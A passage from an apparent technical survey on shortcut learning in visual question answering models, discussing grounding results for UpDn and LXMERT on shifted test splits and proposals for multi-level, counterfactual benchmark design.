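| Test | UpDn | LXMERT |
|---|---|---|
| GQA-OOD, common answers | 63.2%, of which 67% badly grounded | 65.5%, of which 67% badly grounded |
| GQA-OOD, rare answers | 43.7%, of which 64% badly grounded | 47.1%, of which 66% badly grounded |
| GQA-AUG, altered objects | 16.3%, of which 23% badly grounded | 13.8%, of which 35% badly grounded |

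LXMERT is ahead on GQA-OOD's rare answers, but UpDn is ahead on the altered objects. Reich and Schultz note that shifted splits leave less room for shortcuts, because badly grounded correct answers make up a smaller share of all questions than they do in-domain. However, that share is smaller mostly because the models get fewer questions right. Among the correct answers, the share with bad grounding hardly changes. On VQA-CP, too, more than 70% of the correct answers were badly grounded for both models.

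Bad grounding does not always mean that a model used a shortcut, since the annotations may leave out a region that also supports the answer. Accuracies on GQA-AUG are also not directly comparable with those on ordinary questions, because the altered input always contains the object needed for the answer. VLR, a system that finds the answer with fixed rules, scored 39.1% on the original questions and 81.2% on the altered ones.

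The low scores of UpDn and LXMERT were partly due to unreliable training input. When Reich and Schultz corrected the training images' object lists so that they consistently contained the relevant information, accuracy on altered objects rose to 64.4% for UpDn and 58.7% for LXMERT. The models learned to use the objects even though the distribution of training answers did not change.

### Proposals for future benchmarks

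Teney and colleagues suggest that future benchmarks should include several levels and types of shift. The splits could range from random to extreme, and could cover links between visual concepts and words as well as between question types and answers. Teney and colleagues also doubt that one overall accuracy is enough, and suggest charts with a separate axis for each setting.

They also recommend counterfactual examples, which test how answers change when someone deliberately changes the input. In causal notation, this means studying P(A | do(Q, I)) instead of P(A | Q, I), where A is the model's answer, Q the question and I the image. The "do" means that the experimenter sets the question and image instead of taking the combinations that occur in the dataset.

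Existing designs cover parts of this proposal. VQA-VS has nine types of shift but only one level of each. GQA-OOD has one type, but users can get several levels by changing the cutoff for rare answers. The mixed SQuAD training sets come closest to offering several types with several levels of each. They vary the share of exceptions to each of three shortcuts, but each set has only 5,000 questions.

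With several tests, researchers must also decide how to combine the scores. The designers of VQA-VS define the goal as a low total loss over a set ε of shifted distributions:

R(f) = Σ E[loss(f(V, Q), A)], summed over the distributions in ε

Here f is the model, V the image, Q the question and A the correct answer, and E is the average over one distribution. They explicitly choose this total over the loss on the worst distribution. This choice can change which method ranks higher. On the nine VQA-VS test sets, UpDn has a higher mean accuracy than Learned-Mixin+H (46.80% against 45.85%) but a lower minimum (32.43% against 33.36%).

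The number of training runs is another constraint. A benchmark that changes only the test questions needs one trained model for all its scores, but each new level of bias in the training data requires training another model. Testing five levels for each of nine shortcuts would take 45 training runs per method, without repeating any of them with different random seeds.
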